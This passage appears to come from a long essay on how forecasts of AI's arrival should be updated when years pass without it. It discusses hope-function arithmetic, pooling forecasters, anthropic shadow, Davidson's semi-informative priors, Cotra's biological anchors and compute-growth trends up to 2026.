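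### Ninety per cent by 2100

In the 2011 forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a commenter applied the hope function to AI by imagining someone 90% sure that AI would arrive between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. This is equivalent to a desk with 100 drawers that open and about eleven more that are locked. If AI hasn't arrived by 2050, the person should still be 82% sure that it will come by 2100. That probability falls to 47% in 2090 and drops sharply only in the last few years, to 15% in 2098 and 8% in 2099.

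The students' mistakes would cause large errors here. Someone who subtracted 0.9 percentage points for each year that passed without AI would be down to 45% by 2050. Someone who stayed at 90% throughout would, in 2090, give AI a 9% chance of arriving in the next year, when the right figure is under 5%.

The commenter concluded that it is unfair to laugh at old AI predictions, because AI's failure to appear should reduce belief in it only slightly unless the forecaster was highly confident of an early arrival. Other versions in the same thread provide a check on this. One replaces the even spread with a bell curve centred on 2050. Another treats AI as the result of a series of breakthroughs, each of which could come at any time, with an average total wait of 50 years. All the versions start from 90%, but only the even spread has a cut-off in 2100. Some entries below come from the thread, and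 the rest are calculated from its formulas.

| If AI has not arrived by | Even spread, 2000–2100 | Bell curve, standard deviation 10 years | One breakthrough | Five breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 87% | 90% | 84% | 89% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 69% | 61% |
| 2090 | 47% | Under 0.1% | 60% | 33% |

Each probability in the table comes from multiplying the starting odds that AI will ever arrive by the share of the arrival distribution that still lies ahead. If the odds start at 9 to 1 and half the distribution has passed, they fall to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. The bell curve and the even spread both give 82% in 2050, but twenty years later only about 2% of the bell curve still lies ahead, so its probability that AI will ever arrive falls sharply.

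By this rule, the claim is correct that twenty-six years without AI would barely have weakened any of these views. But the drop looks small partly because the starting belief is so high. Going from 90% to 82% nearly doubles the doubt, from 10% to 18%, and someone who began at 50% would be down to 33% after the same wait. The exception for confident early predictions also covers more than the commenter implies. People can laugh at a prediction only once its date has passed, so the exception covers most of the predictions they laugh at. A forecaster who was 90% sure of AI within 20 years, and thought each of those years equally likely, should be 47% sure after 18 years without it.

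Some people in the thread were surprised that requiring more breakthroughs makes belief fall faster in the later decades. This happens because delays in some breakthroughs tend to offset quick progress in others, so the total wait varies less. A single breakthrough with an average wait of 50 years has a standard deviation of 50 years. Five breakthroughs averaging ten years each have the same total average but a standard deviation of only 22 years, which makes a wait of 90 years much less likely.

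The commenter also fitted a bell curve to a survey with a median of 2050 and a 10% chance by 2028, and got a 52% probability that AI would ever arrive if it hadn't by 2070. As the commenter noticed, this mixes up unconditional and conditional forecasts. The survey's probabilities already allowed for the chance that AI never arrives, but the formula requires the distribution of dates *given* that it does. Dividing the survey's 10% and 50% by 0.9, the prior probability that AI ever arrives, before fitting the curve corrects this and lowers the 2070 figure to about 43%.

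The person who started the thread asked whether the chance of AI in the *next ten years* would ever begin to fall. With the even spread, it keeps rising until the last decade, from 9% in 2000 to 16% in 2050 and 47% in 2090. With the bell curve, it peaks at about 58% in the mid-2050s and falls to 16% by 2070.

The forecaster's overall hazard can also fall from the start. Falk and colleagues imagine a drunk man trying the keys on a ring in the dark and forgetting which ones he has tried. If the right key is on the ring, each attempt has the same chance of working, so repeated failure only makes it more likely that he has the wrong keys. The single-breakthrough column works the same way. If AI is possible, the hazard stays at about 2% a year, but the overall hazard starts at 1.8% and drops to 1.2% by 2090.

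### Frailty and mixed populations

Demographers know this effect from death rates. The frailest people tend to die first, so the survivors at any age are sturdier than the group they came from. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) develops life tables that allow for this. Its results imply that ordinary tables understate how fast individuals age.

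Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe a population in which 80% of people face a constant hazard of 6% a year and the other 20% face a constant 1%. The hazard for the whole population starts at 5%, falls to about 3.4% after 30 years and reaches 1.4% after 75, by which time nearly all the survivors belong to the low-risk group. A similar effect may explain why released prisoners reoffend less as time goes on. Those who were going to reoffend may mostly have done so early, or each person may become less likely to reoffend.

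The population's hazard can fall even while the hazard for the people at risk is rising. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 5% of the population are immune, and the hazard for everyone else starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. The overall hazard climbs to a little over 6% after about 45 years, then falls to 1% by year 75, when the hazard for those still at risk is 15%. An AI forecaster could be in the same position if they think that current methods will probably lead to AGI, and that the hazard rises every year if so, but leave a 5% chance that these methods never will. After a long enough wait without AGI, most of their probability will have shifted to that second possibility, and their overall hazard will fall.

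*The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, the companion chapter by Vaupel and Yashin, shows that when individual hazards are constant, the overall hazard falls each year by roughly the variance of the hazards among the survivors. For forecasts, this means that a year without AI lowers the overall hazard a lot when the hypotheses disagree widely about the hazard, and not at all when they agree.

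For one common family of distributions, the gamma, there is an exact formula. If the average hazard starts at c and the variance of frailty is σ² (with average frailty set to 1), the overall hazard after t years is

c / (1 + σ² × c × t).

If the hazard starts at an average of 5% with a variance of 1, it halves to 2.5% after 20 years and falls to 1.7% after 40. The survival curve for this formula is a power law with exponent 1/σ² if time is counted from a date somewhat before the forecast. It is therefore an exact case of the Lindy effect, which here comes from not knowing which constant hazard is right.

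Survival records alone can't distinguish a mixture of constant hazards from a single falling hazard. In a population of people, one can at least look for groups with different hazards. With AI there are no such groups, and only the forecaster's confidence in each hypothesis changes during the wait.

### Three forecasters, ten quiet years

Suppose three forecasters expect constant yearly hazards of 20%, 5% and 1%. A reader who trusts them equally averages them to get a pooled hazard of 8.7%. Then ten years pass without AI.

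| Forecaster's yearly hazard | Weight at the start | Chance the forecaster gave to ten years without AI | Weight after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| 5% | 33% | 60% | 37% |
| 1% | 33% | 90% | 56% |

Each forecaster's new weight is the old weight multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, rescaled so the three weights add up to 100%. The pooled hazard is now about 3.8% (7% of 20%, plus 37% of 5%, plus 56% of 1%). The median wait has grown from 12 years to about 29.

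The reader has learned that the most optimistic forecaster, who had supplied most of the pooled hazard, was probably wrong. None of the three forecasters has changed their mind, and AI hasn't become harder to build.

Ten years say much less about the other two. The wait favours a hazard of 1% over one of 20% by more than 8 to 1, but over one of 5% by only 1.5 to 1. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the same point in 2012, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, with a coin that comes up "AI" in some unknown fraction of years. The 56 years since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, practically rule out a coin that succeeds in nine years out of ten. They also count heavily against one that succeeds in one year out of ten, since 56 failures in a row would then have a probability of 0.3%. But they hardly help anyone choose between an expected wait of 200 years and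 one of two million. (Laplace's rule is a standard way of averaging over all such coins.)

These weights apply to the forecasts, not to the people who made them. If the first forecaster has since switched to a hazard of 5%, the old forecast's failure is no reason to give the new one a weight of 7%, although a reader might reasonably question that forecaster's judgement. The calculation also uses only the fact that AI hasn't arrived. It would give the same table after ten years of rapid progress as after ten years of stagnation, so it leaves out part of what a reader would have learned.

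### Averaging before or after the update

Another method is to have each forecaster update first, then average the three results with equal weights, as before. Each forecaster believes in a constant hazard, so after ten quiet years their forecasts are still 20%, 5% and 1%. The pooled hazard is therefore 8.7%, more than double the 3.8% from averaging first.

Both methods apply Bayes' rule correctly to each forecaster. But weighting the forecasters equally after the wait ignores how likely each thought it was. The forecaster who gave ten years without AI an 11% chance counts as much as the one who gave it 90%. Someone who has only the updated forecasts can correct this by weighting each one by the survival probability in the *original* forecast. The average is then 3.8%, whether updating or averaging comes first.

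A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. A pooling method is "externally Bayesian" if pooling and updating give the same result in either order. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the term to Madansky. A linear pool with fixed weights is not externally Bayesian. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian pooling method.

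A logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each date, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For the three forecasters it gives a constant hazard of about 9.0%, before and after the wait. To see why the order makes no difference, write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the three distributions and w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the weights. Learning that AI hasn't arrived multiplies each distribution by the same factor, ℓ, which is 0 for past dates and 1 for future ones. Because the weights add up to 1,

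(ℓf₁)^w₁ × (ℓf₂)^w₂ × (ℓf₃)^w₃ = ℓ × f₁^w₁ × f₂^w₂ × f₃^w₃.

Each forecaster also has to divide by their own survival probability, 11%, 60% or 90%, so that their updated distribution adds up to 100%. In the geometric mean, these three numbers combine into a single constant, which the final rescaling removes. But they are the only record of how well each forecaster did. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether updating comes before or after pooling because it never shifts weight toward the forecasters who did better. After a century without AI, its hazard would still be 9.0%.

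So external Bayesianity is the wrong requirement if the forecasters are rival hypotheses. If a reader thinks that one of the three is roughly right but doesn't know which, their own belief is already a linear pool of the three. They should update that pool as a whole and let the weights change.

The logarithmic pool suits forecasters who agree about how the world works but have seen different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that if everyone starts with the same probability on a yes-or-no question and updates on private evidence, the pool gives the belief of an imaginary expert whose evidence was as strong as the average of theirs. *Support for Geometric Pooling* also finds that this method has an advantage over linear pooling when agents share a starting belief but have private information. Even then, averaging may be too cautious. If three experts start at 10%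 and independent pieces of evidence take each of them to 20%, the logarithmic pool gives 20%, but someone who had all three pieces of evidence would be at about 56%.

When forecasts of dates are pooled logarithmically, the result depends on how finely the calendar is divided. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to this decade, 20% to the next and 20% to anything later, and another gives 10%, 60% and 30%. Pooling the three periods logarithmically gives a 71% chance of arrival within two decades. Treating the two decades as one period, and so pooling 80% with 70%, gives 75%. A linear pool gives 75% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can both avoid this dependence and satisfy external Bayesianity. A single forecaster can also rule out a date for the whole group, because one zero makes the geometric mean zero. Likewise,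 if one person is certain that AI will arrive eventually, the pooled probability of "never" is zero, whatever probability the others give it.

Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, think these tests are misguided, because a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and needn't behave like one. That is a fair defence for a survey organisation that publishes an average as a summary, but not for a reader who adopts the average as their own forecast, because it is then that reader's belief.

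Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, prefer to keep a set of probabilities rather than combine them into one number. For the three forecasters, the set would contain every possible weighting, and the hazard would range from 1% to 20%. The order of pooling and updating then makes no difference. But the range is still 1% to 20% after ten or even a hundred years without AI, so this approach is of little use to a reader who wants to learn from the wait.

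For AI dates, the linear pool is usually the better choice. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for instance, can both read the published evidence on AI, and much of their disagreement is about what it implies. The best procedure is to pool the original distributions and then condition on AI not having arrived, or to reweight the forecasters if only their updated forecasts are available. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites studies in which the logarithmic pool did well on real forecasts. This is a reason to consider it for combining forecasts made on the same day, but it doesn't help decide whom to believe ten years later. Many surveys weight respondents equally, and adjusting those weights later can matter more than the choice of averaging method.

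### If arrival would leave nobody to notice

Some people expect advanced AI to kill everyone. If it did so as soon as it arrived, nobody would be left to observe that it had arrived. Someone in the 2011 thread raised the possibility that its absence so far might therefore be no evidence at all, but admitted to finding such reasoning confusing.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, make this argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Suppose the chance of a huge eruption in some period is 50%, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, only 1 in 11 includes an eruption. The survivors' record would therefore understate the real risk by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people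 should put no confidence in historical estimates of the risk of events that would certainly wipe them out. If the same is true of AI, the three forecasters should keep their equal weights however long AI takes to arrive.

Thomas (2024) gives the main reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepting that survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and for a long record the two effects cancel out. With the numbers above, humanity would have a 55% chance of surviving each period and only about a 0.25% chance of surviving ten. If the true chance of an eruption were 1 in 11, the chance of surviving ten periods would be about 43%. Correcting the record upwards by a factor of 5.5 ignores how unlikely survival would be at that higher rate.

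The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Catching only big fish with it is no evidence about whether the pond contains small ones. Thomas points out that this depends on how the net got such large holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. A person's conclusions should depend on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence.

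Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have seen a fatal eruption there, so she can clearly infer from a long quiet record that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything Jill knows about its history. They differ only in who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same conclusion.

This reply assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute this. At least one rival rule for reasoning about one's own existence gives the same result. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in their world. It compares a world in which humanity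 had a 1% chance of surviving the Cold War with one in which it had a 90% chance. Starting from even odds, humanity's survival shifts the odds to 90 to 1 in favour of the safer world.

Thomas's reply is the stronger argument, and it applies to AI with little change. If Jill had been watching the Earth for the ten quiet years, she would have cut the weight she gave the 20% forecaster to 7%, and people on Earth should do the same, even if they think AI would have killed them. The question doesn't arise for most published forecasts. HLMI and FAOL, for example, are about what machines could do, and people could easily be alive to see either.

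## Choosing what to count: years, research effort or computing power

The three forecasters in the last section gave AI the same chance of arriving every year, however much anyone spent on building it. But a dollar bought about 100 billion times as much computing in 2020 as in 1956, and far more people were working on AI. If either computing power or the number of researchers affects AI's chance of arriving, then 2020 passing without AI was stronger evidence that AI is hard to build than 1956 passing without it. If every company stopped training new models, further years without AI would be almost no evidence that it is hard to build.

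So before counting failures, a forecaster has to decide what counts as an attempt.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. The same reasoning works for failures. After n failed trials and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

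1 / (n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried this rule on AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. If the count starts at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of it arriving in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

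Davidson rejected that answer because, in 1956, the rule would have implied a 50% chance of AGI arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

By 2020 the length of a trial hardly matters (monthly trials also give about 20% by 2036), but the early optimism still inflates the result. The rule counts only past failures as a reason for doubt, even though ambitious research projects usually take a long time. With very short trials, Laplace's rule turns into Gott's. As Davidson notes, it would then predict that a building that has stood for a month will stand for about one more month.

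### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's alternative keeps Laplace's method of updating but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. The forecaster picks a start date, a definition of a trial and a first-trial probability p, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. A fourth input sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. At Davidson's preferred setting for it, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

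1 / (1/p + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where p is one half. Davidson's central choice for calendar years is 1/300. After 64 failed years, the chance for 2021 is then 1 in 364, or 0.27%. The chance of no AGI in any of the next 16 years is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

since everything in between cancels. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In general, the chance of success within the next k trials is k / (1/p − 1 + n + k), here 16/379.

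A forecaster who starts at 1/300 is in the same position as someone who started with Laplace's rule and has already seen 298 failures. Another 64 years of failure change little, lowering the 5.1% chance of AGI within 16 years by less than one percentage point. For a more optimistic forecaster who started at 1/100, the chance drops from 13.9% to 8.9%. Davidson concludes that the failures to date aren't enough to make AGI very unlikely by 2036, and that people who think it is must have expected from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

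The forecast therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson looked at 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years, but a sample of only successes makes such projects look easier than they are. Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 well-known conjectures a year, although proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. From these and two other comparisons, Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

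The start date matters less. With p at 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AI arriving by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. The start could also be put much earlier, since people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Starting in 5000 BC cuts the figure to 0.2% if every year counts equally, but there was very little technological progress in a Bronze Age year. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure rose to about 3%.

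### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's second unit is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that have gone into AI. A field growing at a steady percentage gets the same number of these trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. Davidson treated 4.3% a year, the long-run growth rate of US research effort, as normal and chose p so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year.

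At 11% growth, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the next 16 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future attempts, but when p is this low, the future attempts matter more.

The third unit is a 1% increase in the computing power, or compute, used for the largest training run so far. Davidson needed a way to convert between compute and research effort. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort had roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research effort as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. A tenfold increase in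 compute then counts as about 11 ordinary years.

| Unit | 1956–2020, in ordinary years | 2021–2036, in ordinary years | Chance of AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 64 | 16 | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 159 | 40 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 194 | 36 to 69 | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The second and third columns follow from Davidson's central inputs, and the other columns are Davidson's results. The compute row has a range because Davidson considered two futures, one where the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million and one where it costs $100 billion. Those futures alone give 7% and 13%. The central figure is higher because Davidson also tried estimates based on the human brain and evolution, some of which start counting much later and so exclude most of the past failures.

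Davidson combined the units by giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted these weights, as with the three forecasters, according to how likely the failures so far were under each hypothesis. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036.

### What has happened to the assumptions

Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest run when Davidson was writing, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036. In the cautious case, where the largest run that year costs $100 million, it would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. xAI released that model in 2025, so nearly all the growth that Davidson's cautious case spread over 16 years happened in about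 five. Training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Another four and a half years at that rate would reach the computing power of the $100 billion run in Davidson's high-spending case for 2036.

All those extra attempts failed, at least by Davidson's definition of AGI. In Davidson's framework with the central inputs, these failures have slightly lowered the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute produces AGI, from about 2.2% in 2020 to 2.0%. But a tenfold increase now takes less than a year and a half, compared with nearly five years on the cautious path, so the yearly chance has roughly tripled, from about 0.5% to 1.4%. A forecaster who counts by compute, and has learned only that companies built much bigger models and still don't have AGI, should therefore expect it sooner than before.

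Davidson's growth rate for research looks low as well. The number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years, according to *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Todd, and OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000.

For readers convinced that AGI couldn't arrive before 2026, Davidson also calculated that another five years of failure would lower the overall 8% to 4.6%. Those five years have now passed, but 4.6% is a poor estimate for today because it relies on the old compute projections and leaves out what people have learned about what the models can do. Davidson designed the method to exclude that kind of evidence, and offered its results as a starting point for people who have such evidence.

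### Are early attempts hopeless?

Treating each calendar year as a trial implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year. That is implausible, because early work on a difficult invention has almost no chance of success when the necessary parts don't exist yet. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer that Epoch AI published, thought the whole approach useless for a related reason. The commenter argued that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all the later ones.

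Davidson accepts that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic and tested how much this assumption matters. In one alternative, AGI requires several independent achievements, such as human-level vision, planning and language. In another, researchers have to complete a series of steps in order. Both make success very unlikely in the early decades, after which the yearly chance climbs to a peak and slowly declines. Davidson adjusted these models so that each gave AGI about a 25% chance in the first 100 years, the same as the simple version. After roughly 50 years, the yearly chances agreed to within a factor of two. For 2036, the simple version gave 4.2%, compared with 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. These figures are higher because the new models take probability away from the 1950s and 1960s and shift much of it to around now.

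This is a good reply to the complaint about 1957, but it depends on two choices. Davidson held the 100-year chance fixed, and someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred separate breakthroughs may well want to lower it. The models also include no information about how many steps remain, so there could be only one. Most of the disagreement about AI dates is over this number. Someone who could see that four big steps were still missing would put the near-term chance well below Davidson's figures, and someone who thought only one was missing would put it higher.

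### Removing the compute already tried

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" uses compute more directly. It forecasts transformative AI, which Cotra defines in the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, and spread probability over a huge range of amounts. Cotra then used forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithms to convert these amounts into dates.

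Developers had already tried the smaller amounts without getting transformative AI, so Cotra took probability away from those and gave it to the larger ones. The step is the same as conditioning on past years, with compute in place of time. If G(c) is the probability that an amount c is enough, and c₀ is the largest amount that anyone has tried, then

P(enough at c | not enough at c₀) = (G(c) − G(c₀)) / (1 − G(c₀)).

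Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2020 spread probability evenly over the powers of ten from 10²² to 10⁴² FLOP, with 5% on each tenfold step. Training GPT-3 had already covered the first step and a half, which eliminated about 7% of the probability. By Grok 4, nearly 24% had been eliminated. The chance that the next tenfold increase is enough therefore rises from 5.4% to 6.5%, because the same 5% is now a larger share of the remaining probability.

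The formula removes too much probability if it is applied strictly. GPT-3, which learned to predict text, didn't transform the economy, but a different system trained with the same compute might have. Todd also estimates that better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective every year, so an amount that was too little in 2020 might be enough later. A forecaster can allow for this by removing only part of the probability, or by measuring compute in units that account for better algorithms.

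According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the original report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved the dates earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. These figures imply a yearly hazard, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already.

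| Period | Chance as seen in 2022 | Chance of no arrival before the period starts | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 15% | 100% | 2% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 85% | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 65% | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 50% | 2.2% |

A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought the drop after 2040, from 3.75% a year to 1%, was surprisingly steep. Those are unconditional probabilities. The hazard, which is conditional on AI not having arrived yet, falls a little less, from 6.3% to 2.2%, but still by almost two-thirds.

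Cotra defended the shape by arguing that spending on large models was growing quickly because it had started low, so each year of the boom added many new attempts. By the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and could no longer increase it so fast. The commenter agreed that growth would slow at some point, but replied that such a sharp drop would be justified only if one were very sure when. Allowing for doubt about the date of the slowdown spreads the decline over more years. The commenter was right, and the same correction applies to the more recent forecasts of a peak around 2030.

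A falling hazard also makes an old forecast age quickly. Cotra's 2022 forecast put about 10% on arrival by 2026. If a reader removes that 10%, the new median is the date when the original forecast reaches 55%, which is around 2045. Four years of waiting have moved the median by five, because it has slipped into the thin decade after the boom. (Cotra's own views have moved a long way since 2022.)

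### Why the hazard might peak around 2030

Todd expects the turning point much sooner than Cotra did in 2022. He estimates that a training run in 2028 could cost about $10 billion, which the biggest technology companies can afford. The next tenfold increase would require investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that trillions. Electricity would also run short, because AI chips were on course to use about 4% of the US supply by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40%. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could fairly easily make five times as many, but 50 times as many would be very hard. Research staff can't keep doubling every few years either, and Todd thinks new algorithms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas.

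Growth in both compute and research would therefore slow between about 2028 and 2032. Todd concludes that if AI capable of contributing to AI research hasn't arrived by then, its yearly chance of arriving drops substantially. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, which Patel thought couldn't continue past the end of the decade, so he described AI's arrival as "this decade or bust". By "bust" he meant a lower chance per year.

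In the invented compute forecast, if compute grows fivefold a year, developers cover 0.7 of a tenfold step each year. Starting from Grok 4, that gives a hazard of 4.6% in the first year, rising to 5.6% in the fifth as the remaining range shrinks. If growth then drops to 50% a year, developers cover less than a fifth of a step, and the hazard falls to 1.5%. It falls because there are fewer new attempts each year, even though AI has not become harder to build and the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about how much compute it takes.

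The peak is therefore tied to the period of fast growth rather than to a fixed date. If a financial crisis stopped the boom in 2027, the hazard would fall at once, but the probability assigned to larger amounts of compute would remain, because nobody would have tried them. A forecaster who counted calendar years would count the late 2020s as failures, while one who counted compute would keep most of the probability for those years and move it to whenever investment recovered.

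### Compute growth in 2026

Figures from 2026 can show how close the limits are, but they can't confirm the slowdown that Todd and Patel describe, which is still a few years off.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training leading language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Compute in the largest single data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3× | Since mid-2024 |
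| New AI computing capacity sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 2.6× | Year to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | To the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | To 2026 |

All these figures come from Epoch AI, mostly from its *Data Insights*, with doubling times converted to yearly growth. Growth has already slowed once, after new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's chips following the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI finds some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips. The record for a single site has also kept rising. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that the largest data centre's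 capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The gap between the first and fifth rows is the strongest support for an approaching limit. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's stock of AI computing grows 2.6-fold, their share of the stock nearly doubles each year. Todd estimated that a $10 billion run in 2028 would occupy about 6% of the world's AI chips for four months. At these growth rates, the largest run would then need every AI chip in the world by about 2032. Developers could delay this by a few years by training for longer, but after that training compute can grow only as fast as the stock.

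Spending trends suggest a similar date for the slowdown in compute growth. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic was paying for computing and infrastructure at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate grew fourfold each year, it would reach $640 billion after two years and about $2.6 trillion after three. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel and his guest, Dylan Patel, discuss whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could set off a sovereign debt crisis. The claim that compute growth will slow by the early 2030s therefore looks sound. Cotra expected spending on training to reach tens of billions of dollars in the 2040s or 2050s, and the current boom is well ahead of that schedule.

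The hazard is much less certain to fall when compute growth slows. Todd makes an exception for AI that can do AI research, since it could replace the missing researchers, and that exception looks more important now than it did in 2025. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, much faster than its computing capacity. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast decidedly faster AI progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. If agents do a growing share of the work, a forecaster who counts only human researcher-years will miss most of the new attempts.

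These figures measure how much AI labour the companies use, not how many discoveries it leads to. Another commenter on Cotra's 2022 post doubted that labour was the main limit on AI research, because many of the most important experiments need enormous amounts of compute. If so, automated researchers would soon have to wait for chips, as human researchers do, and slower growth in compute would lower the hazard. But if better ideas can make up for scarce chips, the hazard could keep rising through the early 2030s while compute growth slows.

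## Separating the passage of time from new evidence

A forecaster's date for a milestone can change because time has passed without the milestone arriving, because new evidence has appeared, or because the forecaster has changed their reasoning. A reader can isolate the effect of waiting only if the old and new dates are the same statistic for the same milestone, under the same assumptions. Conditioning the old forecast on the milestone not having arrived then shows where waiting alone would have put the new date. Any remaining difference came from new evidence or changed reasoning, and usually a reader can separate those two only by consulting the forecaster's own account.

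The effect of waiting is easy to separate out in Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 revision because it gives probabilities for fixed dates rather than a median. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), between the start of 2025 and August, Greenblatt's probability of AI fully automating AI research fell from 25% to 15% for the start of 2029, and from 50% to 45% for the start of 2033. If the original forecast had put 1% on the months before August, ruling them out would lower the 25% only to 24.2%, so the passage of time would explain less than one point of the ten-point fall.

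The rest of the change came mostly from new evidence. The evaluation group METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August was plausible, but models didn't reach it. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but arrival on the earliest dates would have required even faster growth. Greenblatt's probability of arrival between 2029 and 2033 rose from 25% to 30%, which suggests that much of the probability moved only a few years later.

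### Kokotajlo's medians from 2018 to January 2026

Few forecasters have left as long a trail as Kokotajlo. The table follows the history compiled by the AI Futures Project.

| Date of forecast | Median | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | A 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | A 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
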